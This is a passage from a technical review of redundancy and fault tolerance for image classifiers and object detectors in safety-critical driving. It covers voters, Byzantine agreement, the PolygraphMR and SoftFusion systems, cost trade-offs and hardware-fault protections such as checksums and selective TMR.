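A simple voter is easier to make reliable. The German road-sign dataset has 43 classes, so if each of three channels can output any class or nothing, there are 44³ = 85,184 possible combinations, and an engineer can test a majority voter on every one. Soft voting takes probabilities as inputs, which have too many combinations to test exhaustively, but the formula is short enough to check by hand. Zoppi and colleagues also allow the adjudicator to be a trained classifier. It may combine the outputs more accurately, but it can make model errors of its own,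 and no later vote would catch them.

The tests should include ties and missing or late outputs. In Doran and Reif's experiments, the output stage of the fully connected networks chose the earlier digit whenever two had the same score. In a sign classifier, such a rule could settle a tie between speed limits of 20 and 70 by their order in a list. The voter also needs a deadline so that one stalled channel cannot hold up the other two. Every output needs a frame number so that the voter doesn't compare outputs from different images.

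The engineer can protect the voter against hardware faults by applying DMR to it. The voter needs very little computation, so duplicating it takes far fewer resources than duplicating a model. If the function has to keep working after a fault, several voters can run in parallel, but they need a way to reach the same result.

### Byzantine agreement

A component with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including sending different values to different recipients. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes treating faulty or malicious AI models as Byzantine members of a group. The group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* of them, so it needs at least four to tolerate one.

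A single trustworthy voter needs only three channels to outvote a faulty one, because it receives one value from each. A fourth is needed when the channels have to agree among themselves. Suppose A sends "20" to B, and C reports to B that A sent "70". B cannot tell whether A sent two different values or C misreported the one it received. If a fourth channel, D, reports that A sent "20", B has two matching values against one.

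The general rule follows from counting. Let *N* be the number of members and *q* the number that must agree before the group acts, called the quorum. The group has to be able to act when *f* faulty members send nothing, so *q* can be at most *N − f*. To prevent two quorums from approving different answers, any two must share at least one healthy member, which will approve only one answer. Two quorums share at least 2*q − N* members, and up to *f* of those may be faulty, so

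*2q − N ≥ f + 1*

Substituting the largest possible quorum, *q = N − f*, gives *N ≥ 3f + 1*. With four members and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two members, and at most one of them can be faulty. If there are only three members and the quorum is two, two quorums may share just one member, which may be the faulty one.

The usual requirement of 3*f* + 1 members depends on how they communicate. A smaller group can be enough if delivery times are guaranteed and members sign their messages, which lets B prove that A sent two different values. If messages may arrive late, 3*f* + 1 members are still needed, even with signatures.

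The paper recommends Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, an established protocol in which one member, the leader, proposes an answer. The members tell each other which proposal they received, and once enough have the same one, they exchange a second round of messages to commit to it. If the leader fails, another member takes over. For a group of five with one faulty member, the paper suggests acting after three or four approvals. By the counting argument, three is too few, because two groups of three out of five may share only the faulty member.

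This protocol suits copies of a deterministic program, but different classifiers can disagree even when none of them is faulty. If four working models split evenly between the answers 20 and 70, neither answer reaches a quorum of three and changing the leader doesn't help, so the system still needs a fallback.

The models can also agree on a wrong answer. If low sun makes three of four models wrongly output 70, the group will follow every step correctly and still commit to 70. Models that share a mistake count towards *f*, so a group built to tolerate one fault exceeds its limit when two models misread the same image. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee fails in such cases.

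One of its examples shows that safety depends on which action needs the quorum. Four of five modules identify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the consensus is to keep driving. This is right if the object is a bag, but if it is a person, the vote has overruled the only correct module. The same disagreement would be less dangerous if the car needed a quorum to continue at full speed and a single credible detection could slow it.

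## PolygraphMR and SoftFusion: two complete systems measured

PolygraphMR is an image classifier that combines input filters, separately trained models and a decision function that can abstain. Latifi, Zamirai and Mahlke (2020) presented it in *PolygraphMR*, a paper at a conference on dependable systems. *Efficient and Dependable Deep Learning Systems*, Latifi's (2023) doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, describes it in more detail, along with SoftFusion, a related system for object detectors. All the networks in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier, so a current model would probably give different percentages.

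### Why a confidence limit was not enough

The alternative to redundancy that takes the least computation is a single network that abstains when its confidence is below a limit. Latifi tried this with six classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each classifier gave a wrong answer with more than 60% confidence on nearly 10% of the images. The more accurate networks made fewer undetected errors than the older ones at low limits but more at high limits, because their confidence was higher on both right and wrong answers.

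Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help either. Latifi applied temperature scaling to four of the networks. This changed the confidence limit needed for each combination of right answers and undetected errors, but not which combinations each network could reach.

Latifi also examined the errors that AlexNet made with at least 90% confidence. Many of the images showed a partly hidden or blurred object, contained several objects, or involved two classes that look alike. For one photograph labelled "seashore", the network named the mountain behind the shore. No filter or vote could be expected to correct that error, since both answers are reasonable.

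### Building PolygraphMR

The builder starts with a pool of candidate filters. The most useful in Latifi's experiments were two kinds of histogram equalisation (which spreads out the brightness values), local contrast normalisation, a remapping of pixel intensities, gamma correction, and flips along either axis.

To compare two candidate filters, the builder trains a network on each kind of filtered image and compares its confidence with the original network's, separately for images the original got wrong and images it got right. A good filter lowers confidence in wrong answers and leaves confidence in right answers unchanged. On a small network called ConvNet, local histogram equalisation did better on both counts than shrinking the image by 20% and enlarging it again.

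Looking at right and wrong answers separately matters because some filters make networks disagree on both. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing* (2026) measured how strongly various image transformations make networks disagree. Medium and heavy blur had the most consistent effect, while a 90° rotation or a blanked-out square had little. The paper used disagreement to detect unfamiliar images, but in a voting system, disagreement over images that the original network classifies correctly only adds abstentions.

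#### One network for each filter

Every channel in PolygraphMR has its own network, trained on images that have passed through that channel's filter. The filter therefore does not have to preserve the right answer, as long as it keeps the classes distinguishable. For example, a network trained only on mirrored signs, with the original labels, can learn that a mirrored "keep left" sign still means "keep left". However, each channel needs a separate set of weights, which must be trained, stored and maintained.

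Five of the six four-network systems that Latifi built contain at least one flip, including the system for handwritten digits. Latifi expected no gain from a flipped channel for AlexNet and ResNet34, because their training already included randomly flipped images, but the selection procedure chose one for both.

That procedure is a greedy search. It starts with the original network, tries adding each filtered network in turn, and keeps the one that most reduces undetected errors. It repeats this until the system reaches a preset size. The search can miss a pair of filters that work well only together, but it needs far fewer trials than testing every combination.

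#### Setting the two thresholds

The decision function counts a network's vote for a class only if the probability the network gives that class reaches a confidence threshold. The system outputs the class with the most votes only if the number of votes reaches an agreement threshold. If the confidence threshold is below one half, a network can vote for two classes. With a threshold of 0.40, for example, a network that gives "20" a probability of 0.45 and "70" a probability of 0.42 votes for both.

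The builder sets both thresholds after training. A program tries many pairs of thresholds on validation images and counts the right answers and undetected errors for each. It discards any pair if another is better on one count and no worse on the other. The user picks from the remaining pairs, for instance the one with the fewest undetected errors that still keeps 95% of the right answers. If the requirement changes, the user can switch to another pair without retraining.

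#### Running further networks only when needed

The system can label some images without running every network. The builder ranks the networks by their accuracy on a set of training cases. If the agreement threshold is two, the system first runs the two highest-ranked networks. If they agree with enough confidence, it outputs their answer. Otherwise, it runs the next network.

Stopping early can change the result. Suppose the system has four networks with one vote each and an agreement threshold of two. If the first two classify a sign as 70, the other two never run, even though they might both have classified it as 20 and tied the vote. A threshold of three rules this out, because the last network cannot overturn three matching votes, but the system then has to run at least three networks before it can return a result.

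### Redundancy without filters

Before adding filters, Latifi tested how much ordinary redundancy could achieve. Latifi trained between 2 and 30 copies of ConvNet, each from different random starting weights, on the same unfiltered images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The test set had 10,000 images.

| Decision rule | Undetected errors |
|---|---|
| One network, no abstention | 25.2% |
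| Majority vote | About 20%, however many networks |
| All networks agree | Down to 1.0% |
| All agree, each with at least 75% confidence | Down to 0.2% |

If thirty networks each failed independently on a quarter of the images, their vote would almost never be wrong. The actual vote was wrong on about a fifth of the images, so roughly four in five of the original errors remained regardless of the amount of retraining. Shared failures set this lower limit on the vote's error rate.

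Requiring a unanimous vote removed nearly all the errors, but it also reduced right answers from 74.7% to 40.4% of images, a loss of about 1.4 right answers for every error avoided. The system abstained on about 59% of images. That may be acceptable for a sorting machine that can pass difficult items to a person, but a car would have no result most of the time.

### Undetected errors with right answers held constant

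For the main comparison, Latifi set the thresholds so that each system gave as many correct answers as the original network alone. The table shows what share of the original network's undetected errors remained.

| Network and dataset | Right answers | Four retrained networks | Four filtered networks | Six filtered networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST digits | 99.01% | 72.3% | 60.6% | 56.4% |
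| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 74.70% | 71.4% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.50% | 65.3% | 50.9% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet40, CIFAR-10 | 93.07% | 74.9% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 57.40% | 75.1% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 71.46% | 67.5% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Average (geometric mean) | | 71.0% | 59.2% | 51.8% |

The system can abstain on some images and still give as many right answers as the original network, because the vote corrects some of that network's mistakes. The builder raises the thresholds until the number of right answers lost through abstaining equals the number gained from the vote. The system's right answers therefore don't all come from the same images as the original network's.

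Many errors remain. ResNet34 alone misclassifies 28.5% of the ImageNet photographs. With four filtered networks, the system classifies 71.5% correctly and 15.2% incorrectly, and abstains on 13.3%, so more than one in six of the answers it gives are wrong. A safety function would need much stricter thresholds, which would make the system abstain on some photographs it now classifies correctly.

#### What the filters added

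With four networks, retraining and voting alone removed 29.0% of the original errors on average, and the system with input filters removed 40.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several networks. The filters added at most 11.8 percentage points, because the two systems probably also differed in their voting rule.

In an experiment with ConvNet, filters improved error detection much more than the voting rule did. Latifi started with six retrained networks, a majority vote and a confidence threshold. With the adjustable agreement threshold added, the system detected a further 4.1% of the original errors. It detected another 18.5% when filtered networks replaced five of the retrained ones.

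Latifi then trained 100 unfiltered copies of ConvNet and gave them the same decision function. They detected 15.3% less than the six filtered networks. If all these percentages are shares of the original errors, going from six retrained networks to 100 improved detection by only about 3 points. For this network, varying the inputs to six channels would therefore work far better than retraining alone.

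This may not carry over equally well to other networks. Increasing the number of filtered networks from four to six reduced the remaining errors by 27% for ConvNet but by only 5% for DenseNet40. Latifi considers four the best compromise for most of the networks.

### What each saving contributed

Four networks of equal size need about four times the energy of one, and four times as long if they run one after another on one graphics processor. Latifi reduced this overhead in two ways.

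The system can store and move numbers with fewer bits than a single network can. AlexNet alone began to lose accuracy below 17 bits per number. A system of four AlexNets with filtered inputs kept the original accuracy down to 14 bits, because the networks compensated for one another's rounding errors. The other systems could also use two to four fewer bits than their single networks.

The second saving comes from running further networks only when needed. Most test images needed only two of the four. Adding up the changes that Latifi reports gives these averages, relative to a single network and assuming that four full-precision networks need exactly four times its resources:

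| Four filtered networks | Energy | Average time per image | Original errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, all run | 400% | 400% | 59.2% |
| Lower precision, all run | About 324% | About 325% | 64.6% |
| Lower precision, run when needed | 185.5% | 186.3% | 66.5% |

The final system detects 33.5% of the original errors with less than 86.5% overhead in energy and average time. Lowering precision produced about a third of the savings but three-quarters of the loss in detection. Running networks only when needed produced the other two-thirds of the savings and reduced detection by 2 percentage points, so it is the better choice for a team that wants only one of these measures. Used alone, it would reduce energy and average time to roughly 2.3 times those of a single network.

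The evidence for the lower-precision figures is also weaker, because Latifi measured the full-precision networks on an NVIDIA TITAN X graphics processor but used a simulator to estimate the savings from packing 14-bit numbers. For AlexNet, lower precision reduced the share of errors detected from 35.4% to 28.1%, a larger loss than the average.

#### The slowest images

The 86.3% overhead in time is an average, and some images take longer. When the networks keep disagreeing on an image, all four have to run, so running networks only when needed saves no time. Such images are likely to come in groups, for example throughout a drive into low sun, so the system is slowest when its answer matters most.

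Latifi argues that the delay is tolerable, citing a limit of 100 milliseconds for the slowest response of a self-driving system. ResNet34, the most demanding of the six networks, takes just under 17 milliseconds, so four runs in a row take up to 68. That leaves about 30 milliseconds for everything else the car must compute. At 30 frames a second, 68 milliseconds is also about twice the interval between frames, so a run of difficult images would create a backlog unless the system skipped frames. With two processors, the networks can run in pairs. This brings the average time back to that of a single network, but a difficult image still takes two rounds.

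### SoftFusion: four views of a scene in one batch

SoftFusion applies a similar idea to object detectors, without any retraining. Latifi started from the finding that five detectors missed an average of 44.4% of the objects in COCO. An object counted as missed unless a predicted box reached an IoU of 0.75 with the true one, so some of the "missed" objects did have a box, but it was misplaced.

The system makes extra images in levels, and each level doubles the total number of images. The first level adds a mirrored copy. The second enlarges or shifts both images, which gives four. Eight images therefore need only three transformations, instead of seven if each extra image had its own. Latifi used only geometric changes to avoid retraining the detector. Filters such as histogram equalisation alter the brightness values, which can make the original detector much less accurate.

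The detector then processes all the images in one batch. A graphics processor often has idle capacity when it works on a single image, and a batch uses it. For YOLOv4 on an NVIDIA V100, a batch of four took only 22% longer than one image.

Next, the system reverses each geometric change so that all the boxes refer to the original image. Starting with the most confident box, it finds others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set IoU, usually between 0.5 and 0.7. It merges them by averaging their positions, weighted by confidence and the number of votes so far. The system keeps a merged box if the box has enough votes.

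Anyone who rebuilds the system has to decide how many votes a box needs. Latifi recommends a threshold of half the number of images, but the published algorithm keeps a box only if its votes exceed the threshold. With four images, a box therefore needs three votes instead of two.

#### Gains and delays by detector

The table compares each detector alone with the four-image version on COCO. Average precision ranges from 0 to 100, and the times are calculated from the published frame rates.

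| Detector | Average precision | Average recall, up to 100 boxes | Time per image | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 31.4 → 32.1 | 40.3 → 41.8 | 16 → 19 ms | 21% |
| YOLOv3 | 38.1 → 40.4 | 51.0 → 54.0 | 19 → 24 ms | 27% |
| YOLOv4 | 47.2 → 48.9 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 10 → 13 ms | 22% |
| RetinaNet | 40.4 → 41.0 | 56.3 → 59.7 | 51 → 169 ms | 232% |
| Faster R-CNN | 43.0 → 44.1 | 53.3 → 58.5 | 111 → 345 ms | 210% |

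Latifi summarises the results as a 3.45% gain in average precision with less than 25% added latency. The gain is relative to each detector's own score, and on COCO the absolute gain is 0.6 to 2.3 points. The published scores for the two test datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC, give a relative gain closer to 3.2%.

The latency figure holds only as an average over the three fast detectors. The two slower ones took more than three times as long, presumably because one large image already keeps the processor busy. An engineer should therefore time a batch on the actual hardware before assuming that extra views add little latency.

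Most of the gain in average precision came from the mirrored copy alone. It raised YOLOv4's score from 47.2 to 48.5 and slowed the detector by 17%. The next two images added another 0.4 points for YOLOv4 but nothing for EfficientDet-D0 or RetinaNet, although they raised recall for those two detectors.

### Better accuracy and detected errors

PolygraphMR's headline figure of 33.5% is the share of errors that no longer reach the user as answers, whereas SoftFusion's 3.45% is an improvement in a score. SoftFusion also has no way to abstain, so when all four views miss a pedestrian, it reports no pedestrian, just as the detector alone would.

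*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* distinguishes reliability from accuracy, defining reliability as the probability that a system does not output errors. Discarding an output can therefore improve reliability while leaving accuracy unchanged or making it worse.

Latifi's comparison of PolygraphMR with a better single network shows the difference. These are the results per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, calculated from the published rates:

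| System | Approximate cost | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 alone | 1 | 915 | 85 | 0 |
| DenseNet40 alone | 6.5 | 931 | 69 | 0 |
| Four filtered ResNet20s | 4 | 915 | 43 | 42 |
| The same with both savings | 1.6 | 915 | 46 | 39 |

Latifi concludes that PolygraphMR is the more efficient way to reduce errors, and the table supports this for undetected errors. But DenseNet40 gives 16 more right answers, while PolygraphMR adds none. PolygraphMR is clearly better for the dashboard display, which can go blank. A function without a good fallback might need the extra right answers more.

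SoftFusion reduced the number of missed objects by 9.7%. If that figure is relative to the original number of misses, about 40% of all objects are still missed. Latifi doesn't report how many false boxes the merging added or removed, and didn't test whether detecting a pedestrian in only one of the four views could serve as a warning to slow down.

Latifi presents SoftFusion as a complement to combining several sensors, or as a way to reduce the number needed. In earlier work, combining a camera with a laser scanner improved average precision by 4.02%, with up to twice the computation. SoftFusion's gain is similar, but only the laser scanner still works when mud covers the camera.

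### Altering inputs without retraining

SoftFusion works only if the detector copes with the altered images without retraining. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) ran four kinds of classifier on three sets of medical images and averaged the predictions over 50 randomly altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases and rose by 1.6 points in the other. The largest fall was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for a ResNet-18 on images of bowel tissue.

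Medeiros attributes most of the damage to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using averages stored during training. Altered images shift those values, but the stored averages stay the same. This makes the errors systematic, so adding more copies doesn't average them out. Switching from averaging to majority voting made little difference. Including the original image helped when there were few copies, reducing one network's loss from 37.0 points to 8.6 with one altered copy.

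The study is weak evidence about road scenes. It is a single-author preprint that used small models and images of only 28 × 28 pixels, where even a slight rotation changes much of the picture. Its networks were also trained only on unaltered images, whereas developers commonly include mirrored images when they train object detectors, which may be why mirroring worked so well in SoftFusion. PolygraphMR avoids the problem by training each network on images passed through that network's filter.

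### Evidence on newer models

Searches turned up no independent replication of PolygraphMR or SoftFusion, and no test of either on current models. In the closest later work, Wen and Machida studied three-version systems that combine diverse models with varied inputs (cited by Gao and colleagues), and Nagao and Machida tested more recent detectors with different designs and cameras. Neither line of work repeats Latifi's comparison between filtered networks and the same number of retrained ones.

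That comparison is the most important one to repeat, because a modern classifier trains on far more heavily altered images than AlexNet did. Its copies may already give the same output when contrast or orientation changes, in which case a filtered channel would add little diversity. Flipped channels helped AlexNet and ResNet34, which suggests that some benefit could remain, but results from two old networks are not enough to confirm it.

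Latifi's experiments also leave out several failures that the pattern should cover. They include no manipulated images or hardware faults, although Latifi suggests that SoftFusion could help identify attacks. PolygraphMR's test images came from the same collections as its training images, so its results don't show what happens in fog or with an unknown sign. Latifi chose SoftFusion's settings for COCO using a fifth of the validation images and reported scores on the validation set. Those scores are slightly too favourable unless they exclude that fifth.

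## Cost and coverage compared with full replication

PolygraphMR reduces model errors and full replication catches hardware faults, so comparing the two designs by price alone would be misleading.

### What each design multiplies

Redundancy most obviously adds inference, the computation that a model performs on each image. Energy use grows roughly with inference, and so does delay if the channels take turns on one processor. Each set of weights takes up memory, and each extra camera must be bought, wired, calibrated and kept clean. The remaining work is in development: training the models, maintaining them as signs and cameras change, and collecting the evidence for a safety case.

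The table compares three designs with three channels each. The numbers are multiples of what a single model needs.

| Cost | Identical copies | One model, altered inputs | Separately trained filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference and energy | 3 | 3, plus filters | 3, plus filters |
| Memory for weights | 3 on separate devices | 1 | 3 |
| Worst-case delay on one processor | 3 | 3, plus filters | 3, plus filters |
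| Cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Maintenance | One model | One model and its filters | Three models and their filters |
| Evidence for the safety case | One model; independence of the hardware | One model, tested behind every filter | Three models, and how often they fail together |

Altering the input of one stored model saves two training runs and two sets of weights, but doesn't reduce the amount of inference. Running the channels as one batch, as SoftFusion does, can reduce the delay but doesn't remove the extra computation.

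The cost of training matters less as the number of cars grows. Suppose two extra models cost €400,000 to train and test, and a processor that can run three channels costs €40 more than a single-channel one. For 1,000 cars, the larger processors add €40,000, so training and testing account for most of the extra cost. For 100,000 cars, the processors add €4 million, and the choice between training one model and training three has little effect on the total.

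### Running the third channel only when needed

Suppose one run of the model costs 1, in any unit, and each filter costs 0.02. Three unfiltered copies cost 3. The filtered system can start with two channels and run the third only when they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of images, the average cost is

*2 × 1.02 + 0.10 × 1.02 = 2.142*, or about 2.14.

An image that needs the third channel costs 3 × 1.02 = 3.06. For a filter cost *c* and a disagreement rate *d*, the average cost per image is *(1 + c)(2 + d)*.

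| First two channels disagree on | Average cost | Saving compared with three unfiltered runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of images | 2.04 | 32% |
| 5% | 2.09 | 30% |
| 10% | 2.14 | 29% |
| 25% | 2.30 | 24% |
| 50% | 2.55 | 15% |
| 100% | 3.06 | −2% |

Under majority voting, running the third channel only when the first two disagree gives the same result as running all three, because the third cannot overturn two matching votes. PolygraphMR, with four networks and a threshold of two, does not have this guarantee.

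Stopping early works less well under other voting rules. On image 1 in the earlier voting example, channels A and B slightly favored "70", while C gave "20" a probability of 0.90. Soft voting with equal weights would choose "20", by 1.74 to 1.13, but a system that stopped after A and B would output "70". Under a unanimity rule, the system can stop when the first two channels disagree, since it will abstain in any case. But it has to run the third channel on the other 90% of images, so the average rises to 2.96.

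Comparing 2.14 with 3 also overstates the filtered design's advantage, because a team can stage full replication too, running the third copy only when the first two disagree. Identical copies on healthy hardware never disagree, so the third almost never runs and the average is very close to 2. The filtered system's average is about 7% higher, which is worthwhile only if the system catches failures that identical copies would repeat.

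A filter that never changes an answer keeps the average cost at 2.04 but reveals no model errors. Detecting errors requires some disagreement, which raises the average. In the invented filter example, the contrast change caused disagreement on about 4% of images and heavy blur on 27%, which would put the average costs at roughly 2.1 and 2.3.

#### Sizing the hardware for the worst case

A processor sized for the average of 2.14 runs per image may be too slow for the car, because some images need more. If one run takes 15 milliseconds and a new frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds, the average image takes 32.1 milliseconds on one processor, which just fits. An image that needs all three channels takes 45.9 milliseconds, so the processor is still busy when the next frame arrives.

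One late image may do no harm, but delays accumulate if low sun raises the disagreement rate to 50%. The average image then takes 38.3 milliseconds, so the system falls about 5 milliseconds further behind with each frame. After 200 frames, it is processing an image of the road from a second ago.

The engineer therefore has to size the hardware for 3.06 runs, slightly more than unfiltered triplication needs, or let the system abstain when the third run would come too late. A second processor also solves the problem here. The first two channels run in parallel in 15.3 milliseconds and the third takes another 15.3, so the slowest image takes 30.6 milliseconds.

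Staging does reduce energy use and heat, and it frees processor time for less urgent tasks. These benefits matter more in a battery-powered device than in a car whose processor is switched on anyway.

Leaving the third channel idle also creates a new risk, since a permanent defect in it can stay hidden until the system has to use its vote. Running it on 1% of the images where the first two channels agree would test it about every four seconds and add less than 0.01 channel runs per image on average.

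### Cheaper protection against hardware faults

Full replication is an expensive way to catch bit flips, and researchers have found several ways to protect a single model for less.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes redundancy in space, which uses separate hardware, from redundancy in time, which repeats the calculation on the same hardware. Repeating needs no extra chip but takes longer, and a permanent defect will usually corrupt both runs. The survey also describes a compromise between duplication and triplication, in which two copies of a register each carry a parity bit. The parity bits show which copy is faulty, and the system overwrites it with the good one. Compared with full triplication (TMR) on a programmable chip, this halves the logic overhead but reduces the storage register overhead by only 16.7%.

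#### Repeating only the close calls

A staged design can also start with one run instead of two. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, in *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, repeat a run only if the network's two most likely classes have similar probabilities. A small calculation error can reverse a lead of 0.51 to 0.47, but reversing a lead of 0.95 to 0.02 takes a much larger error.

The tests used seven image classifiers that store intermediate results as 8-bit numbers. Each test flipped one random bit in one of those results, and the flip counted as harmful if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the classifier's top two probabilities were less than 0.01 apart, 11.9% of flips were harmful on average, compared with less than 1% over all images. Repeating the inference when the top two probabilities were close caught 90% of the harmful flips and increased the number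 of inferences by 17%.

Repeating a run cannot reveal a model error, and the rule also misses any hardware error that produces a confident wrong answer. Unfamiliar images tend to produce close probabilities, which trigger a second run, so a long stretch of them can push the overhead towards the worst case of 100%.

To catch the remaining errors, Mahmoud and colleagues duplicate part of the network. A layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each come from one set of weights. Errors in some maps are much more harmful than errors in others. Calculating only the most vulnerable maps twice caught 90% of harmful errors with 62% more operations. Combining this duplication with the repeated runs caught 99.78% with about 48% more operations on average, and about 21% more for ResNet50.

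Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the run time on a small NVIDIA computer for embedded systems. It rose by 1.6% on the graphics processor and 7.7% on the main processor. These times include the duplicated feature maps but not the repeated runs, so the complete method takes longer.

#### Checksums inside the network

*Maintaining Sanity* (Jung, So and colleagues, 2024) uses checksums built into each layer to correct errors. In a layer with seven outputs, for example, the engineer adds an eighth output whose weights are the negative sum of the other seven sets of weights. The eight outputs then add up to zero for any input, apart from rounding. If a bit flip changes a weight or an output, the sum is no longer zero.

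With three more outputs, the system can locate the fault. Each is the negative sum of a group of the original outputs, those whose number in binary has a 1 in a given position, counting from the right. Output 6 is 110 in binary, so it belongs to the second and third groups. If the checks for those two groups fail and the first passes, the fault is in output 6, and the system can recalculate it from the others. A layer with *n* outputs needs ⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉ + 1 extra outputs, which is 4 for seven outputs and 11 for a thousand.

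These checks cannot reveal a corrupted input to the layer, because the outputs add up to zero for any input. Jung and colleagues therefore send two copies of the image through the network, compare them after each main layer, and repeat the calculation if they differ.

The tests covered four networks, with 1,000 faults in the weights and 1,000 in the layer inputs of each. Each test used a single fault in an exponent bit (one of the bits that set a number's size), and the results count only faults that would have changed a correct answer. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the four networks.

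| Protection | Weight faults caught | Input faults caught | Extra run time | Extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum that only detects faults | 99.6–100% | 86–98% | 5–42% | 0.04–1.3% |
| One stored model, run three times | 0% | 100% | 107–192% | None |
| Three stored models | 100% | 100% | 159–207% | 200% |
| Checksums that correct faults, with two copies of the image | 99.6–99.9% | 99.6–99.9% | 123–144% | 0.5–9% |

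The method in *Maintaining Sanity* has an average run-time overhead of about 135%, compared with 187% for three stored models. The overhead of about 72% given in the abstract is the ratio of these two figures, not the overhead itself. The method takes 2.35 times as long to run as an unprotected network, while three stored models take 2.87 times as long. It therefore saves 18% of the run time of three stored models, and a far larger share of their memory.

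Detection alone looks even more efficient. It added only 5% to 7% to the run time of the three larger networks (the 42% is for LeNet-5, a very small one). It may be all the hardware protection the dashboard display needs, since the display is allowed to go blank. After an alarm, the system should reload the weights from a protected copy, because repeating the run with a corrupted weight would repeat the error.

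Running one stored model three times caught none of the weight faults, since all three runs read the same corrupted weight. Designs that alter the inputs of one model, such as DIVRED, may have the same weakness. The outputs might differ with altered images, but Jung and colleagues didn't test that case. A team that chooses such a design to save memory should add a checksum or use error-correcting memory for the weights.

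#### Tripling only the important weights

Selective TMR stores three copies of some weights and takes a majority vote on their values. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, choose these weights by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its causes. Each neuron passes its relevance score *R* back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

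*R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j*

Here *z_ij* is what input *i* contributed to neuron *j*, and *z_j* is the sum of all contributions. If three inputs contributed 7, 2 and 1 to a neuron with a score of 0.50, they receive 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The method ranks the weights by relevance and triplicates the top 1%.

In the comparison, one in 10,000 stored bits was assumed to flip, and each method could lose up to 5% accuracy. The table shows how much extra memory each method needed.

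| Method | AlexNet, MNIST digits | VGG16, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full TMR | 200% | 200% |
| Tripling the largest weights | 21% | 16% |
| Tripling the most relevant weights | 1% | 1% |

VGG16 takes up 522 MB, so full TMR would add more than 1 GB and the relevance method only about 5 MB, or 1%. But two extra copies of 1% of the weights should add 2%, so the 1% figure may refer to the share of weights that the method protects. More importantly, the algorithm published by Soroush and colleagues flips bits only in the weights it has chosen to protect, so if the experiments followed it, the other 99% of the weights stayed intact.

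Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, got a very different result at the same error rate. They flipped bits throughout the network, and AlexNet became highly resilient only when they protected every channel (in this study, a set of weights within a layer). Their AlexNet has about 21.6 million weights of 32 bits each, so an error rate of one in 10,000 flips about 69,000 bits. About one in 32 of these flips hits a weight's highest exponent bit, which makes a typical small weight extremely large. Protecting 1% of the weights would still leave more than 2,000 such flips.

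Range checks remove most such values. Ahmadilivani and colleagues record the normal range of each channel's outputs on the training data, then duplicate the vulnerable channels and apply three rules:

1. If one copy's output is out of range, use the other.
2. If both are in range but differ, use the smaller, because networks tolerate small errors better than large ones.
3. If both are out of range, or an unduplicated channel is, set the output to zero.

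Duplicating every channel worked about as well as triplication and needed half the extra memory. With range checks on all channels, duplicating only 15% of the weights let the networks withstand error rates several orders of magnitude higher than unprotected networks could.

Range checks work well for 32-bit numbers, because corruption can make them enormous. They are much less effective for networks that use 8-bit numbers, where correct results fill the whole range, so a corrupted value looks normal. Many deployed systems use 8-bit numbers for speed, so a team should check the number format before relying on range checks.

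#### A reliable part inside an ordinary network

Doran and Veljanovska propose a hybrid network that uses reliable execution only for the part that a safety decision depends on. Their example is a stop sign, which is the only octagonal sign. The network classifies the image as usual, while a separate block measures the distance from the sign's centre to its edge all the way round and looks for eight corners. The system accepts "stop" only if this block confirms the shape. A parking sign needs no confirmation, because misreading it is not dangerous.

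Both paths share the first layer of the network, which detects edges. To execute it reliably, the program does every multiplication twice, compares the results, and repeats the operation if they differ. An error counter rises with each mismatch and falls with each success, so the program can recover from an isolated error but reports a persistent fault.

In a Python prototype, the first layer took 649 seconds with the redundant multiplications and 302 without them. Ordinary optimised software took 0.05 seconds, so the ratio between the two prototype times, about 2.1, is more informative than the times themselves, though it could also change in dedicated hardware. Doran and Veljanovska injected no faults, so their study shows that the design is feasible but not how many faults it would catch.

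Unlike the other hardware protections, the shape check can also reject some model errors, such as a round sign that the network classifies as "stop". It cannot catch a 20 sign classified as a 70 sign, because both have the same shape.

#### Several small networks instead of three large ones

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. A bit flip in its configuration memory changes the circuit itself, and the change lasts until the system reloads the configuration. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning*, protect such a chip by replacing one large classifier with several small ones. (This Gao is not the one who led the traffic-sign study.)

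Three networks with 20, 32 and 44 layers took about as long per image as one network with 110 layers. Together they used about 1.7 times its logic and registers, 1.2 times its memory blocks and three-quarters of its arithmetic units. Full triple modular redundancy (TMR) multiplies each of these resources by at least three, and the chip didn't have enough arithmetic units for three copies of the 110-layer network.

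The combined small networks classified about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.67% for the large network. When a fault hit the arithmetic circuits of one small network, their combined accuracy stayed above 90% for almost every harmful bit. When one network stopped working, it stayed above 93%.

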